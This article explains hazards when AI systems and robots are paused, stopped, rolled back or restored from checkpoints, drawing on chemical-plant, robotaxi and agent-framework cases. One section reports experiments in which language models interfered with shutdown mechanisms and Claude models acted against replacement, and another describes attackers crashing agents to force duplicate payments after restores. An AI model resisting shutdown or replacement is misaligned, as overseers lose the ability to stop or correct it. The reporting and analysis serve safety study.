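# Hazards that appear when AI systems are paused, rolled back or run in reduced modes

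## What an operating state is and how changing it can cause harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in service usually runs normally, but engineers sometimes pause it for maintenance, restart it after a crash, return it to an earlier version when an update causes problems, or pass its work to a smaller model when the servers are full. A system's *operating state* is the condition it is running in. A *transition* is the change from one operating state to another, including the time the change takes. A system that is safe in normal running can still cause harm during or after a transition, even when no part has failed.

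Here, a pause means halting a running system or a training run. The word is also used for proposed moratoriums on AI development, which are a separate subject.

### The states and the words for moving between them

| Operating state | What it means |
|---|---|
| Normal | The full system runs as its operators intend, with its usual safeguards |
| Paused | The system or training run has halted, and its operators expect to continue it |
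| Resumed | The system runs again after a pause, using state from before the pause |
| Rolled back | The deployed model has gone back to an earlier version |
| Reduced | The system runs with less than its normal parts, for example a smaller model, compressed weights or a missing filter |
| Under test | Developers run the system to measure it, often with different tools or safeguards from those in public use |

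The states can overlap. An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps using tools, for example to send mail or run code. If an agent resumes after a pause while its usual model is still down, it is both resumed and reduced.

Some engineers write operating states into the control software. The autonomous racing vehicle in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has a normal mode, a degradation mode and an emergency stop. Three checks on the vehicle's estimate of its own position and motion each output a mode, and the software uses the most conservative one. In degradation mode the vehicle keeps driving under lower speed limits. In an emergency stop the controller brakes and overrides the racing line.

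Commercial agents are harder to assess from outside. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interrupting AI agents, reports that many deployed agents still lack rollback, sandboxing or transactional safeguards (ways to make a group of actions succeed or fail together). It also cites a 2025 index of thirty agents by Staufer and colleagues, which found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. Because the index covers only public information, it may understate what the agents can do.

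A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of part of a system's state, and to *restore* an agent or a training run is to restart it from a checkpoint. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) documents that a checkpoint can omit state the restored agent needs. Strictly, a *rollback* returns a deployed model to an earlier version, but papers on agents also use the word for a restore.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), for example, defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint plus a compensating action for each side effect the agent has already committed, if such an action is available. A payment is an *external effect*, a change the agent has made outside itself, so restoring the agent does not undo it. A refund can compensate for a payment, but it is hard to think of anything that compensates for a confidential file mailed to the wrong person. Repeating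 an action is a related worry unless the action is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it several times has the same result as doing it once. Setting a delivery address is idempotent, but placing an order usually is not.

A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. Switching a system off does not always put it in a safe state. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall over. The survey also distinguishes three meanings of "recovery": removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for achieving the goal, and continuing the task. A robot can do one of these without being able to do the next. A *fallback* is whatever takes over while the normal system is unavailable or blocked, and may be another model, a simple program or a person.

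A *hazard* is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, whether or not any part has failed. Older methods of safety analysis mostly look for broken components. In *STPA Primer*, Leveson (2013) presents a method based on systems theory and reports that it finds more causes than they do, many of which involve no failure. Hazards that arise when a system changes operating state often involve no failure either.

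### A deployed system is more than its weights

Public discussion of AI tends to focus on the model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions. They define a model as its trained parameters (the *weights*) and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

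The division between a model and the system around it has already mattered in court. Sun and colleagues report that, in a Chinese case over an application called AlienChat, the court placed the fault for obscene output with the system's developer rather than the underlying model, because components around the model had elicited the behavior. If the court was right about the cause, the same weights might not have produced obscene output in a different setting.

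*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) gives auditors a finer division of layers. The first layer around the model prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The next is an "embedding" of ordinary software that stores data, connects the model to users and can detect and intercept the model's failures. The audit examines how all of these work together in a given use.

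An agent also has a harness, the software that assembles its prompt and executes its tool calls. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harness with four separate stores of state that the agent reads and writes, plus control and audit logs that the harness keeps elsewhere. Deleting turns from the prompt does not undo the file writes or requests the agent made during those turns.

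An operating state also includes people. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) treats the person with final responsibility as a natural single point in the system, and proposes measuring whether the system can continue safely, degrade automatically or wait in a controlled state while that person is temporarily absent. When a system's only reviewer goes home, the conditions it runs under change even though its software hasn't.

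A deployed system therefore includes at least the weights, prompts, filters, memory, tools, saved data and the people who watch it. Different teams often manage these parts on different machines, and one part can change state without the others. A vendor can replace the weights while the customer keeps using prompts tuned for the old ones. A safety filter can crash while the model behind it keeps running. The system then either *fails open*, letting requests through unchecked, or *fails closed*, blocking them, depending on how someone configured it beforehand.

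### Three ways a transition does harm

When the parts of an operating state can change separately, a transition can cause harm because saved state no longer matches current conditions, because the new operating state lacks a protection the old one had, or because people and services relied on the old one.

The following invented example includes all of these. A furniture maker uses an agent to buy plywood. By 5 p.m. on Friday, the agent has compared quotes and chosen a supplier for 500 sheets at €40 each, or €20,000 in total. The order has passed the company's approval check, which lets any order under €25,000 through without a human signature. Before the agent sends the order, an engineer pauses the agent for maintenance on the finance system, and the agent's plan is saved.

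Over the weekend, the supplier raises its price to €46 and sells its plywood business to another firm. The new owner still fills incoming orders but takes three weeks to deliver instead of one day. The company's finance department, for unrelated reasons, lowers the approval limit to €15,000. At 9 a.m. on Monday, the engineer resumes the agent, and it sends the order, which is the next step in its plan.

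That plan is now 64 hours old. It relies on a price that nobody offers any more and a supplier that has left the trade. If the order form accepts the current list price, the company pays €23,000 for plywood that it budgeted at €20,000, and waits three weeks for it. The storage returned exactly what the agent had saved on Friday, but by Monday that information was out of date.

The approval rule fails in a different way. An order started on Monday is checked against the company's new, tighter limit and held for a signature. The resumed order passed its check on Friday under the old limit, and the agent restarts at the step after that check, so the order is never checked against the new limit or reviewed by a person.

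The pause also affects the workshop, which was expecting plywood by Monday. Nobody told the foreman about the pause, so when he notices on Saturday that no confirmation has arrived, he orders 500 sheets from a local merchant. He has become an unplanned fallback. When the agent's order also goes out on Monday, the company has bought a thousand sheets. An idempotent order, such as one with a unique number that lets the supplier ignore repeats, would not have prevented this, because the foreman bought from a different firm. If he had done nothing, the workshop would have stood idle, which would also have harmed people who relied on the agent.

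Fixing one of these problems leaves the others in place. Fetching fresh quotes on Monday corrects the price but not the missed approval. Repeating the approval check sends the order to a manager, but a manager who doesn't know about the foreman's call may well sign it. Discarding the plan and starting again would fix both the price and the approval. But if the agent had paid a deposit on Friday, it would no longer have a record of the payment and might pay again.

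This hazard also exists in normal operation. A price can change in the second between a quote and an order, and programmers have long known that the gap between checking a condition and acting on it is a source of errors. But the pause stretches that gap from perhaps a second to 64 hours, over a weekend when nobody is watching, and several things can change in that time. The system is therefore unsafe to resume, even though its designer may have been right not to guard against changes within one second.

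### A precedent from chemical plants

Chemical engineers have counted accidents by operating state for decades. The best-known figure is that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operations. It appears in a safety digest by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal body that investigates chemical accidents. The board took it from a 1995 handbook by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-sponsored organization, and the handbook cites a 1992 survey of large property losses in the hydrocarbon and chemical industries. The figure therefore appears to count expensive accidents, and its data are more than thirty years old. The board also does not specify in the digest whether "more often" means per hour of operation or something else.

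The board adds that half of the process safety incidents in refining happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. This figure comes from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a Chemical Processing article by two ExxonMobil engineers, Ostrowski and Keim. They write that a typical refining or petrochemical facility spends less than 10 percent of its time in transient operations but has more than 50 percent of its incidents then. At face value, incidents are at least nine times as frequent per hour in transient operations as in steady running (50/10 against 50/90).

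However, their transient category includes emergency responses and losses of containment as well as planned starts and stops, so some hours count as transient because an accident is already under way. The percentages come from Duguid's 1998 work, and if he defined the category the same way, the definition accounts for part of the excess.

Other counts are lower. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) reports a 2016 analysis of major losses in onshore oil, gas and petrochemicals. Failures of operation were the main cause of 57 percent of the losses, and 63 percent of those occurred during transient operations, most often start-up. Failures of operation during transient operations were therefore the main cause of about 36 percent of all the losses, measured by money and not by injuries. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers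 (AIChE), counts only incidents during start-up of continuous process equipment. These made up three (8 percent) of the 38 major incidents that the board had investigated since 1998, and they killed 22 people.

The spread from 8 percent to over 50 probably reflects what each author counted more than any real disagreement. Only the figures that adjust for time spent in each state help show how dangerous an hour of start-up is. None of the figures gives a rate for AI systems, but the causes apply to them better than the figures do. The bulletin lists inexact instructions, operators with little practice at a rare procedure, time pressure, and equipment in a non-standard condition, such as valves in the wrong position. Clarke adds that hazard analyses often concentrate on steady operation. Evaluators of AI do the same.

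EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) and Clarke both describe a 2013 explosion at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, that shows how such causes combine. The plant alternated between two heat exchangers, keeping one in service and the other on standby. The clean standby unit had been isolated for 16 months, but during that time propane had got in through a valve that leaked or that someone opened by mistake. When staff apparently sent hot water to the unit to bring it into service, the propane expanded with no open path to the pressure relief system, and the unit burst about three minutes later. The explosion killed two people and injured 167.

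In the plywood order's terms, the plant's information about its standby unit was 16 months out of date, and a protection that applied when the unit was in service did not apply when it was on standby. Clarke notes that the plant had no operating procedure for making the switch.

The way a plant stops also affects how it can start again. An emergency shutdown may damage equipment or leave the plant in a different safe state than a normal shutdown would, and *Understanding and Managing Risk during Transient Operations* asks whether the plant then needs a separate start-up procedure. Similarly, an AI agent that an operator kills halfway through a payment may need a different restart procedure from one that finishes the payment and then pauses.

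## Stopping a system in the middle of a task

Stopping a machine, like any other action, can make matters worse, depending on when it happens and what is around the machine at the time. For some machines the risk is small, as with a printer that loses power halfway down a page and wastes a sheet of paper.

A robot that balances on two wheels stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its lean. If we treat it as a rigid pole with its mass at a height h of 0.9 meters, a small initial lean θ₀ grows roughly as θ₀ cosh(t/τ) once the motors lose power, where τ = √(h/g), or about 0.3 seconds. A lean of one degree then passes 45 degrees after about 1.4 seconds, so a bystander has only that long to step back. The designer can make the robot lower a stand before the motors go off, but the robot then has to stay powered for some time after someone presses the stop button.

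IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop, which a balancing robot needs, brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

A stopped car may block a piece of road that somebody else needs. The industry uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stopped state that a driverless car falls back to. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term only means a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car moved off again when it should have stayed where it was, and in 2025 many Waymo cars there remained stopped when they should have moved.

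### The Cruise pull-over of October 2023

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. After the crash, a law firm investigated the company's conduct, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analyzed the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides in driverless cars. Koopman built a single timeline from them.

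At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman crossing against the signal had stopped in the lane next to the Cruise car's. A human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking at that moment to avoid hitting her, but it started half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

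| Seconds after contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect and see the car already pulling over |
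| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels' rotations and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The software had more than one way of stopping after a collision, including an emergency stop that would have kept the car where it was. After a side impact, it was designed to stop in the outermost lane instead, presumably to clear the road. According to Exponent, the root cause of the second movement was that the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the map labeled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not recognize the position as a stopping place. If either the classification or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed put.

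A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman notes that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a search for broken components would miss this kind of hazard. A comparison of wheel speeds, a check with a different purpose, ended the dragging. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

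Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff before moving. They connected within five seconds of the impact, so a wait of about three seconds would have let them connect while the car was still stationary. They would have needed more time to understand the scene, though one operator later described seeing the pedestrian on the hood and hearing the bumps. Koopman also conjectures, plausibly, that the car moved so soon because the public had criticized robotaxis that stopped and blocked traffic.

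Somebody had to make sure the car stayed still even after its final stop. Emergency crews reached the scene about eight minutes after the crash and used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff not to move it while they freed the woman.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the October crash, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the federal road safety regulator's closing summary of its investigation. That is the company's own claim, and Cruise has since ceased operating. Koopman also recommends assuming that the two investigation reports, which Cruise paid for, present the company as favorably as possible. However, the times and speeds come largely from the car's own recordings and are unfavorable to Cruise.

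### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote employee to confirm that it can go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

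Waymo (2026) gave the CPUC a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. A car that has requested confirmation waits for an answer, so some cars stood at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to their depots.

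Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20 employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A car that joins at that point waits 15 minutes. The stationary cars also add to the congestion, which may cause further stops.

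Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, which leaves fewer than 64 in which someone had to retrieve the car. The company cautions that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic, and that without expert review it can't be certain the help was necessary in every case. So 1,593 probably overstates how many cars stood waiting at dark traffic signals. The count also doesn't include how long the worst stops lasted or where they happened.

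*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire. In seven incidents, Waymo cars held up public transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

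The reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Delayed reporting may explain part of this. But suspending a service only stops new rides, and the cars still have to get off the road, some of them through the same dark intersections. It seems to have taken hours to park the fleet.

City dispatchers also had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, and the city estimates that dispatchers spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. During an earlier emergency on June 8, 2025, dispatchers had made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

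Waymo's account and the city's don't quite agree. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars by hand, while the city documents at least four and believes it undercounted, because its staff put emergency work before record-keeping. Waymo also reported no notable problems with dark traffic signals in the first hours. But at 2:20 p.m., when the first fire crew reached the substation that caused the outage, a Waymo was blocking traffic, though it is unclear why that car had stopped. The city concedes it cannot easily separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

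A single car can reasonably wait for an answer at a dark traffic signal, but waiting became a problem when hundreds of cars met the same condition on the same afternoon and relied on the same group of people. A commentary at Stanford CIS, a law school research center, adds that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which may be difficult if the operator's system treats each car as independent.

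Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. These changes address the overload, but it is less clear how much they would help cars that cannot reach remote staff at all. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the blackout also took out cellular networks. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now require some proof that operators can handle an earthquake.

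The argument continued through 2026, much of it over access to information. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative at first declined to give the CPUC the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets. The company released its figures three weeks later. The city still lacked the durations and locations of the stalls, which it wanted for disaster planning, and it asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with fleet size. An August 2026 letter on a request from Waymo (CPUC, 2026) records that CPUC staff had asked for more information and that the company then supplied it, including its procedures for rider safety during operational disruptions.

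### What a stop command leaves running in a software agent

A software agent can leave problems behind when it stops, even though it has no body to fall over or block a street. Imagine the furniture maker from the plywood example has an agent that updates its web shop. The manager tells it to raise the prices of 1,200 products by 8 percent, and the agent writes and starts a small program to do this. After the program has changed 700 prices, the manager realizes that the increase should have been 3 percent and presses stop.

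A stop command may not reach the agent right away. A stop button sends a message to the agent's harness, but a simple harness checks for such messages only between steps. If it is waiting for a tool call to finish, it may not register the message for several minutes. Closing the chat window may only hide the agent's output while the agent keeps running. Typing "stop" into the chat is also unreliable, because the model receives the word as ordinary text. It doesn't process the word until its next turn, and may not act on it even then.

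Even if the harness gets the message to stop, it may already have sent a tool call, such as a request to change the 701st price on the shop's server, which another company runs. The harness can stop waiting for the reply, but that doesn't cancel the request. Its log now has a call with no result, and nobody can tell from the log alone whether the price changed. Whoever restarts the agent needs to find out first, or the agent may repeat the action.

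On most operating systems, ending a process does not automatically end its child processes, the programs it started. If the harness kills only the agent process it launched, the price program may carry on to product 1,200 while the manager's screen shows "stopped". To end everything, the harness has to keep the agent's processes together in a group or container and kill that as a whole. A sandbox can provide that kind of boundary, but *The Law of Stop* found that many deployed agents lack sandboxing. A helper agent on another machine needs its own stop command.

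Jobs that an agent has scheduled in other systems still run after the agent is stopped. At the start of its task, the agent set the mail system to send the new price list to trade customers at 8 p.m. The mail system's own scheduler runs that job, and it has no connection to the harness. At 8 p.m. the customers receive a list in which some prices are 8 percent higher and others have not changed.

The mixed list is an example of half-written data. A database can prevent it with a *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the program had put all 1,200 changes into one transaction, stopping it before the end would have left the old prices in place. For a file, a program can write the new version under a temporary name and swap it in once it is complete. Neither technique covers effects outside the system that provides it, so the shop's database can undo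 a price change but not an email that quotes the new price.

Finally, the program may hold a *lock*, a marker that keeps other programs from changing the price table while it works. If the program stops without releasing the lock, the evening stock update waits indefinitely, so engineers often make locks expire after a few minutes. But if the harness has wrongly reported that the program stopped, the lock may expire while the program is still writing, letting two programs change the table at once. The table needs a further safeguard, such as a number that increases each time a program takes the lock, so that it can reject writes carrying an old number.

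Stopping a system quickly can conflict with stopping it cleanly. Unix-like systems have one signal that tells a process to shut down, which gives it a chance to finish up, and another that ends it immediately. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, sends the first signal and by default waits 30 seconds before sending the second. That suits a web server, but an agent in the middle of a ten-minute job will probably not finish in time. A manager who sees an agent deleting the wrong files, however, wants it to stop immediately, even if that leaves data half-written. An agent therefore needs both kinds of stop, much as a machine may need both category 0 and category 1 stops, and the person pressing the stop button needs to know which kind it triggers.

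### Whether models act differently when they expect to be stopped

So far the model itself has had almost no effect on whether the stop works. Experiments in 2025 tested whether that is a safe assumption.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, gave models simple math problems on a computer where they could run commands. After a few problems, the model received a message that the machine would shut down if it went on to the next one. OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was explicitly told to allow it. With so few runs, the underlying rate in the second case could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 percent.

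Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They pointed out that the prompt asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, without specifying which mattered more. The models' written reasoning was mostly about completing the task. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared in the models they tested.

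This is good evidence against reading the original result as a drive for self-preservation, but weaker evidence that the behavior is harmless in practice. A manager who tells an agent to update 1,200 prices rarely says what it should do if someone interrupts it, so deployed agents may often work under the kind of ambiguous instruction that Palisade used. A failed stop is a problem for the manager even if the model was only trying to finish the job.

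Palisade then tested more models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). Some still interfered with shutdown when told not to, and in the most extreme condition a model did so in 97 percent of runs. The rates depended heavily on wording. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text from the operator, than in the user's message, even though operators would normally put such a rule in the system prompt. These are contrived tests on 2025 models, so the percentages shouldn't be assumed to apply to newer ones. Whatever the rates, the stop mechanism should sit where the agent's tools cannot reach it.

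Anthropic has changed how it retires models, partly because they might resist being replaced. *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in the company's tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic committed to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about later models, though it did not commit to act on them. One hope is that a model will have less reason to resist a retirement that isn't final. That is plausible but would need testing, for instance by running the same replacement scenario with and without the preservation commitment in the prompt.

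### What a halt "in a safe state" requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system the Act classes as high-risk be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. The wording is still a useful standard for the cases above, although the article would not apply directly to most of them, since the Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle legislation and an agent that edits furniture prices is unlikely to count as high-risk.

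A stop button can halt a system, but the developer still has to work out which state is safe to stop in, and the answer changes from moment to moment. A driverless car should usually leave the traffic lane before stopping, but not if a person is underneath it. An agent making a long series of price changes could stop safely before the first change or after the last, but if it is stopped at the 700th, it needs either to undo the changes or to tell someone about them. The system also needs enough power, time and working communication to reach the safe state after the command arrives, and the operator needs a way to check that it got there.

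Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for arguing that an autonomous system is safe, and their method applies to this problem. They attach "defeaters" to a claim, which are reasons to doubt it or to believe the opposite, and the developer must answer these with evidence or further claims. For example, the defeaters for the claim that a robotaxi is safe once it has stopped include a pedestrian under the car, an ambulance behind it, and several hundred other robotaxis stopping on the same afternoon. A developer who cannot answer them has to make a narrower claim that can be tested, perhaps that the car is safe to leave standing for two minutes if remote staff can reach it within that time.

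## Restarting an agent from a checkpoint

An agent that crashes three hours into a task loses all that work unless something saved its progress. Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, therefore save checkpoints during a task and restore one after a crash. The restored agent can do harm even when its saved state is intact.

### What a checkpoint saves

*Safe to Resume?* examines the checkpoints of 12 agent systems and sorts them by what they cover.

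Framework-state checkpoints hold the agent's records, such as the conversation, intermediate results and remaining steps. LangGraph, a widely used framework, divides a workflow into steps and saves a checkpoint after each. When it restores a checkpoint, it reruns everything after that point, including calls to models and tools. CrewAI, another framework, saves a checkpoint by default whenever a task finishes. Neither framework saves the files the agent has been editing.

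Workspace checkpoints, which are common in coding agents, store a project's files. The Hermes agent copies a project just before changing it, though it skips any file over 10 MB and by default keeps only 20 checkpoints per project. Cline, a coding assistant, saves a checkpoint after file changes and terminal commands, and its users can restore the files, the task history or both. These checkpoints generally leave out running programs and any software the agent installed elsewhere on the machine.

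The most complete kind of checkpoint copies a whole virtual machine. E2B, a service that provides isolated cloud machines for agents, saves both the file system and the memory, including running programs. These copies take more resources to make and store, and on E2B the developer has to decide when to make them.

No checkpoint saves the outside world. Even a perfect copy of the agent's machine doesn't contain a bank's accounts, an email recipient's mailbox or a company's current staff list. A restored agent therefore acts in the present with records from when the checkpoint was saved.

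### Five ways a correct restore goes wrong

*Safe to Resume?* defines five failures, none of which needs a damaged checkpoint or a bug in the code that restores it.

A checkpoint has *missing internal state* when it leaves out something inside the agent system that the rest of the task depends on. In the researchers' demonstration on Hermes, the system saves a software project's files just before an agent removes malicious code from them. The agent then runs a security scan on the cleaned files and records a pass, but the checkpoint does not include the scan result. When the user restores the files, the malicious code comes back but the pass stays, and the agent releases the infected project as verified.

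A checkpoint may also include everything the task needs but have *inconsistent parts*, copied or restored from different moments. Suppose Cline, a coding agent, patches a security hole, tests the patched file and records that the tests passed. If the user then restores the files from before the patch but keeps the later task history, the agent may submit the unpatched file without testing it again.

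*Changed external facts* can make a saved decision wrong. In a second demonstration, Cline saved a checkpoint when an agent was about to install a mail-forwarding rule on a disposable test mailbox. The agent later selected the user's real mailbox for a read-only check. The user then restored the task history, which brought back the pending installation. But the mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so the agent installed the rule there and the service began forwarding real mail.

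A restored agent also repeats the steps that followed the checkpoint, and they may go differently the second time. For example, an agent might run a random sample of a program's tests before releasing it. If the first sample catches a defect but the agent crashes before recording the result, the restored agent may draw another sample that misses the defect and release the program. Anyone who can trigger restores can repeat this until a sample passes.

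A restore can produce *forgotten external effects*. For example, an agent asks a cloud provider for a new access key and crashes before recording which key it received. The restored agent asks again, gets a second key and manages only that one. The first key still works, but nobody has a record of it.

The study puts the condition about external facts into symbols. Let s be the saved state and W the state of the outside world, and let Γ(s, W) equal 1 if the judgments and assumptions recorded in s hold in W, and 0 if they don't. When the framework saves the checkpoint at time t₁, Γ(s, W(t₁)) = 1. By the time t₂ at which it restores the checkpoint, the world has moved on, and the agent can rely on its saved decisions only if

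Γ(s, W(t₂)) = 1.

For the plywood order, Γ was 1 on Friday afternoon. By Monday it was 0, and either the new price or the new approval limit would have been enough to change it.

The condition is hard to compute because agents rarely list the facts that their plans depend on. In their test runs, the researchers counted 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the saved state. The most frequent was "now", with 222 uses, followed by "current state" with 178. An agent that resumes on Monday and reads "now" in Friday's plan will take it to mean Monday. If the plan gave a date and time, a program could at least detect the gap. None of the systems in the study had a general mechanism for rechecking such facts after a restore.

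### How often the failures occur

To measure the failures, the researchers took 347 tasks from two collections of agent tests, TerminalBench and AgentBench, and ran each on five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. Every run used DeepSeek-v4. In each run, they picked one checkpoint at random, restored it with the system's own mechanism and checked for each failure. They repeated the later steps three times to detect replays that took a different path.

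| System (347 runs each) | Missing internal state | Inconsistent parts | Changed external facts | Different path on replay | Forgotten external effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |
| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

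The averages depend heavily on which systems the researchers chose. All the inconsistent checkpoints came from Hermes and Cline, where they affected about 70 percent of runs. E2B copies the whole machine, so as expected it had no missing or inconsistent state, but it did no better than Hermes on changed external facts. CrewAI had no problems with changed external facts because its checkpoints in this test dated from the start of a task, before the agent had learned anything about the outside world that could go out of date.

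The study counts a piece of state or an output as "security-relevant" if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. That covers most of what an agent does on purpose, so a replay in which the agent repairs a program differently but equally well could count as a failure. The 67.7 percent is best read as the share of runs in which a replay differed in a way that might matter, and many of those differences may have been harmless. The researchers checked their automated pipeline by hand and found few errors, but they used the same definitions, so the check doesn't establish how serious the failures were.

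The researchers built an attack on each of a sample of 30 confirmed failures. All 30 attacks succeeded, which is better evidence that the failures are serious. However, the attacks assumed that the user had already given the agent instructions written by the attacker.

The choice of tasks biases the figures in the other direction. Most of the tasks involve local files, databases or simulated households, and few involve sending money or messages. The 2.3 percent for forgotten external effects is therefore a poor guide to an agent that regularly pays invoices. Changed facts are probably undercounted as well, because less changes when a test restores a checkpoint soon after the run than during a weekend pause.

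### The same $500, sent twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the case a company would probably notice first. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent attaches a new random reference number to each transfer, and the bank rejects any reference number it has already processed. Bob also runs the service the agent contacts to confirm the receipt.

| Event | In the agent's records | In the bank's records |
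|---|---|---|
| The framework saves a checkpoint | $500 to Bob, not yet sent | Nothing |
| The agent sends the money under reference A | $500 sent, reference A | $500 under A |
| Bob's service returns a malformed reply and the agent crashes | Lost | $500 under A |
| The framework restores the checkpoint | $500 to Bob, not yet sent | $500 under A |
| The agent sends the money under reference B | $500 sent, reference B | $500 under A and $500 under B |

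Bob now has $1,000, and each transfer looks legitimate on its own. He can crash the agent again to get another $500. An honest service that happened to fail at the same moment would have caused the same double payment.

The reference number is an *idempotency key*. It lets the receiver ignore repeated requests, as a unique order number would for the plywood supplier. It works if the sender repeats the request under the same key. A conventional program can do this by storing the request and sending it again. The restored agent has no stored request, so its model writes a new one, which gets a new key.

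If an agent repeats a payment after restarting from a checkpoint, comparing the contents of the two requests is not a reliable way to detect the duplicate, because the model may word the payment note differently the second time. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it always pick the most likely next word, but the text can still differ because rounding in graphics processors can vary between runs. Two identical requests may also both be genuine, such as two separate transfers of $500.

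Part of the fault here is an ordinary programming error. A conventional program that generated a random key after its checkpoint, then lost it in a crash, would also pay twice. The fix in both cases is to create the key before the checkpoint and save it. With a model, the developer also can't count on the rest of the request staying the same after a restart.

Zheng and colleagues tested the scenario with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate transfer and none of the ten runs without one did, which indicates that the restore caused the duplicates. With only ten runs, the true rate after a restore could still be as low as about 70 percent. The researchers also placed the checkpoint just before the payment, where it does the most damage, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a deployed agent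 would crash after a payment but before the next checkpoint.

Similar faults also occur without an attacker. The same researchers found user reports of repeated effects or related faults for all 12 frameworks and agent products they examined, including resent emails in CrewAI and repeated card charges in the automation tool n8n. They did not reproduce the reported faults.

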